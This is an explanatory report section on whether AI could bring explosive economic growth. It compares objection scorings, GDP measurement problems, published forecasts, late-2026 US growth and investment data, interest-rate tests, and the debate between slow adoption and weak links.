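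People might also prefer to consume the output instead of building more machines with it. This would slow growth, but people wouldn't have to give up consumption for long to get fast growth. If growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested, Binder's doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half becomes 50 months for one that reinvests a fifth, and 12.5 months for one that reinvests four-fifths. The economy that reinvests four-fifths starts with a quarter of the consumption of the one that reinvests a fifth, but consumes more after 33 months.

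Trammell and Korinek reach a stronger result for machines that keep improving. Returns on investment then rise so much that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth, unless extra consumption loses its value ever more steeply as people get richer.

Output would have to grow a lot to reach that point. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting custom-built mansions or round-the-clock personal care. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so an economy doubling every year would get there in a few years. Growth beyond that would increasingly depend on people finding new things to want, or on companies and governments building up capital to keep ahead of each other.

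Demand could hold up even if people had no wages, because the income from machines would go to their owners, who could spend it on consumption or on more machines. In the fastest-growing economies, most output goes into expanding production anyway, and the buyers are investors. Demand would run short only if owners wanted neither to consume nor to invest. Mass poverty in such an economy would be a failure of distribution, and it could coexist with very fast growth.

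### How Erdil and Besiroglu scored the objections

Their review judges how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth, assuming that AI can do most or all human work.

| Objection | Verdict | Probability that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Land, energy and other inputs that are hard to expand | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | 10–33% |
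| AI that is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Statistics that miss the growth | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Research that is harder than expected | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Preference for human-made goods | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely | 1–10% |

Nine obstacles that are each unlikely to block explosive growth could still be likely to block it together. If they were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be between 9% and 57%, or 24% using the midpoint of each obstacle's range. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given such AI, and call anything below 20% unreasonably low. They argue that the obstacles would tend to fail together, because AI good enough to get round one would probably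 get round others. This is plausible, but their overall estimate depends on it as much as on the nine individual judgments.

Trammell is more worried about fixed supplies. He gives about a one-in-three chance that some good permanently limits GDP before the GDP growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths, aspects of governance and the human touch. The supply of artefacts such as ancient vases cannot grow, whereas workers can move into human-made services.

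*On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises GATE, a later growth model from Epoch AI that by default predicts roughly 30% of additional growth a year, for leaving out regulatory, legal and social frictions. GATE's makers acknowledge the omission, but the critic argues that these frictions determine what happens unless AI advances very rapidly. Erdil and Besiroglu do discuss them, but their 10–33% is a judgement and doesn't come from a model.

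### Physical output and measured GDP

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the objection about statistics mainly as one about errors, such as leaving out free online services. They cite an estimate that counting free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. Trammell's objection, however, would apply even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly.

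Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. When a good becomes abundant, its price can fall so far that people spend less on it in total, so its growth counts for less.

In a hypothetical economy that produces manufactured goods and live performances, people at first spend 80% of their money on the goods. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.5. The quantity of goods doubles every year, while the number of performances stays the same.

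| Year | Quantity of goods | Share of spending on goods | Real GDP | GDP growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 1.67 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 33% | 3.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 11% | 4.44 | 11% |
| 7 | 128 | 3% | 4.85 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.4% | 4.98 | 0.4% |

After ten years the factories make a thousand times as much, but GDP has risen only fivefold and has almost stopped growing. The GDP figure is accurate, because these people already have more goods than they can enjoy and would much rather have another concert than more goods.

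The performances don't have to involve humans. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell called this possibility "Baumol after full automation". Machines might make every existing good abundant while inventing new ones that are slow to produce at first. Spending would shift to the new goods, and by the time those became abundant, it would have shifted again to newer ones.

New goods can even lower measured growth while making everyone better off. In one of Trammell's examples, the food supply grows by 5% a year until someone invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, plus the music, yet GDP growth gradually falls from 5% to 1%. If the quartets then disappear, GDP drops and ends up lower than if nobody had invented them, although people have the same amount of food. Real GDP therefore depends on what an economy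 produced in the past as well as on what it produces now.

Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is between people using different measures. Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices needed for the conversion. Jones and Tonetti, like Moll and Imas, forecast GDP or income. Steel production could double every year while GDP grew by less than 10%, in which case both sides would be right. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by world product as statistical agencies measure it, but say they would still care about an explosion in energy use, chip production or military strength that did not show up in GDP. Trammell doubts that any single measure will be enough, and suggests using energy consumption to track how fast people are using up physical resources.

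## Forecasts and the growth data so far

Most published forecasts are of GDP or productivity, and they range from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year to an extra 30.

According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the two low-end forecasts use the same formula, which essentially multiplies the share of production that AI affects by the average cost saving there. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to affect about 4.6% of production within ten years and to cut costs there by about 14%. This gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel thought firms could profitably use AI for far more tasks, which raised the gain to between 0.5 and 1.3 points a year. If AI affected 40% of production and cut costs there by a quarter over ten years, the formula would give one point a year. The formula is an approximation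 for small changes, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that do everything.

Epoch AI's GATE model is at the high end of the forecasts. In the model, investment in computing makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, cites Epoch AI's more cautious suggestion that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions are met.

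*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 forecasters with excellent track records predicted US growth, both overall and under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots can help in any home or factory.

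| Forecast | Period | Condition | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Ten years | AI affects few tasks | 0.07 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Ten years | AI affects many more tasks | 0.5–1.3 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Surveyed economists, 2025–26 | 2045–49 | None | 2.5% a year (US) |
| Surveyed economists, 2025–26 | 2045–49 | Rapid scenario | 3.5% a year (US) |
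| Surveyed AI experts, 2025–26 | 2045–49 | Rapid scenario | 5.3% a year (US) |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | 10–15 years | AI's abilities keep growing very fast | 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline |
| Davidson, 2021 | By 2100 | None | Over 30% a year is "plausible but far from certain" |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | By 2100 | AI can do most or all human work | About even odds of 30% a year |
| GATE, 2025 | The transition to full automation | Default settings | Roughly 30 points a year of extra growth |

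Even the lower growth rates would produce large gains over time. Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles output in that time, 16.6% raises it tenfold, and 30% raises it 51-fold.

Some people at AI companies expect much faster growth than economists do. Moll and Imas cite two people at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and a researcher there advises planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas suspect that such people extrapolate from their own surroundings, and have bet that US output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033.

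### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found the opposite in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Disagreement about AI's effects within a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance in these forecasts, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest comes from each forecaster's uncertainty.

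The 0.3% is so small partly because the economists expect growth to differ little between the scenarios. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. They expect growth of 3.3% if it happens and about 2.3% otherwise, so moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same move would add 3.7 points, and disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. The survey therefore shows that capabilities explain little of the disagreement among people who expect modest effects, but capabilities could still explain much of the gap between those people and Erdil and Besiroglu.

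Still, the surveyed AI experts' forecasts are close to the economists'. They forecast 5.3% growth, which is well below explosive growth, although they give a one-in-ten chance of at least 9.3%. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the main sample did, but its economic forecasts were similar. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical growth figures shown in the survey. In an older survey cited by Davidson, every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but the questions did not mention advanced AI.

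None of these surveys asked about full automation. If AI surpassed people at most tasks, the remaining tasks could still limit growth, and the rapid scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. Models that assume full automation mostly agree that growth could be much faster. Even Moll and Imas say that standard growth theory allows the economy to double every year. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AI overtakes most workers.

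The remaining disagreement is about whether real economies would behave like the models. Moll and Imas list five things that double-digit growth requires:

- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued heavy spending on whatever machines produce
- buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value
- explosive progress in technology because AI automates research

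Machines that could do every task would remove the technical barrier to the first and the last, but not the others. Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the most prominent defenders of explosive growth, already assume such machines, or something close to them, when they give it even odds. They therefore think these other obstacles could well prevent it.

### Growth, productivity and investment in late 2026

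US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so growth during an AI transition would have to stay above that rate for several years to look historically unusual. The middle column below is a rough guide based on the models described earlier.

| Measure | Early in a transition | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Above 4% for several years, and rising | 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second |
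| Labour productivity growth | Well above its long-run 2.2%, and rising | 2.4% over the past year |
| Manufacturing output | Growing very fast, led by machinery | Up 0.8% over the past year |
| AI investment | Several percent of GDP, with returns holding up | About 1.5% of GDP in 2025 |
| Labour's share of output | Falling steadily | 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 |

The 4.3% figure in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) is for a single quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth. World product is still growing at roughly 3% a year. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, cites World Bank figures in which world productivity growth slowed from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to about 0.8% in the 2020s.

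Much of AI's contribution to US growth so far has come from building data centres rather than from using AI. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Part of this investment doesn't count towards US output, because imports of chips and other AI goods also surged (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

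Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the quarter covered by BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year over the business cycle that began in late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the improvement probably reflects factors that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far.

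Manufacturing shows no sign of an industrial explosion. Its productivity fell by 0.1% over the past year, and its output has grown by only 0.1% a year since 2019. In Binder's simulations, machinery and metals are the first to start growing rapidly, but only once robots can do every job.

The investment figure is rough. Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $448 billion in 2025, in an economy of about $30 trillion. Some of that money went abroad or had little to do with AI. Official statistics have no category for AI. The closest is data centres, which the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* puts at only 1% of business investment.

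Large cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). A boom like this would be expected both early in a transition and in a bubble. The macroeconomists in that survey see little risk of a recession soon, and name a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next one. If AI can replace workers, the companies should keep earning good returns as they build more data centres, whereas in a bubble returns would fall as soon as capacity outgrew demand.

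The labour share looks most like an early transition. Over the past year, real hourly pay rose by 0.7% while productivity rose by 2.4%, so a smaller part of output went to workers. But the share was falling long before generative AI, and it also falls when companies raise profit margins for unrelated reasons. The surveyed economists expect it to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 50% by 2050 overall, and to 45% under rapid progress, though their measure may differ from the one in the table. A modest decline is therefore also consistent with ordinary growth forecasts.

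### What interest rates imply

If investors expected explosive growth soon, they should already be demanding higher interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have proposed using long-term rates to test this. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push rates up. The standard formula is

real interest rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption per person,

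where, as in Binder's calculation of saving, ρ reflects people's impatience and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 2% goes with a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% with a rate of about 27%.

However, investors are uncertain, which weakens the test more than one might expect. Suppose they think growth will be 2% for ten years and may then jump to 30% for the next twenty. The same formula gives the following yearly returns on a 30-year inflation-protected bond.

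| Probability of the jump | Real return on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.4% |
| 100% | 19.2% |

If the jump happens, investors will be over 200 times richer and will hardly care about the bond's payout. A 10% chance of that makes a 30-year bond about 10% less valuable today, which raises its annual yield by only a third of a percentage point. A real rate of 3 or 4% is therefore strong evidence that investors are not nearly certain of explosive growth, but it is compatible with their giving it a one-in-ten chance.

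Actual borrowing costs are far below those in the bottom rows. Wiseman reports that high mortgage rates have hurt home building, which shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Real rates of 10% or more would have hurt it far more.

Other objections apply even to the strong version of the test. Interest rates reflect investors' beliefs, so if investors share the surveyed economists' expectations, low rates add no independent evidence. Workers who expect machines to cut their wages may save more, which would push rates down. New kinds of goods could also keep extra consumption valuable as people get richer, so a given growth rate would raise interest rates less.

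A rise in interest rates would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from government borrowing, AI companies' demand for funding, or fear of a catastrophe. Such fear could raise rates because people who doubt they will be alive in thirty years have little reason to save that far ahead.

### Why output has changed so little

AI's abilities have grown enormously while output has grown at an ordinary pace. One explanation is that most firms still make little use of AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found that 69% of firms use AI, but the executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If everyone worked 40 hours a week and AI doubled what they got done in 1.5 of those hours, output would rise by less than 4%. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity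 or employment over the past three years. On average, they expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Economists in the Karger survey often gave adoption lags as their reason for expecting modest growth, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, likewise says in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that transformations take time. On this view, growth will pick up as firms learn to use existing AI.

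The weak-link account predicts a smaller rise in growth, as with computers, because people and physical processes would still limit output after firms had fully adopted AI.

The best evidence would come from firms that already use AI heavily. If adoption lags are the main problem, these firms' total output per worker should rise well above that of similar firms that use AI less, and the national figures should follow as others catch up. If weak links are the main problem, heavy users would write code or draft contracts much faster but complete few extra projects, and the people who do the remaining work would become scarcer and better paid. Researchers would need to follow the same firms over time, because Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI.

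National data could also help test whether slow adoption explains why AI has not sped up growth. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with 3.35% of US working hours in 2024, and economists expect 24% by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. If AI use reached that level and productivity still grew by about 2% a year, slow adoption would no longer be a convincing explanation.

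The two accounts overlap, since firms take so long partly because they have to redesign work to get around the weak links. Faster growth alone would not show that a transition had begun. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts technologies that have lasting effects on growth with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. If AI made every firm 15% more productive over ten years, annual growth would rise by about 1.4 percentage points during that decade and then fall back to its old rate.
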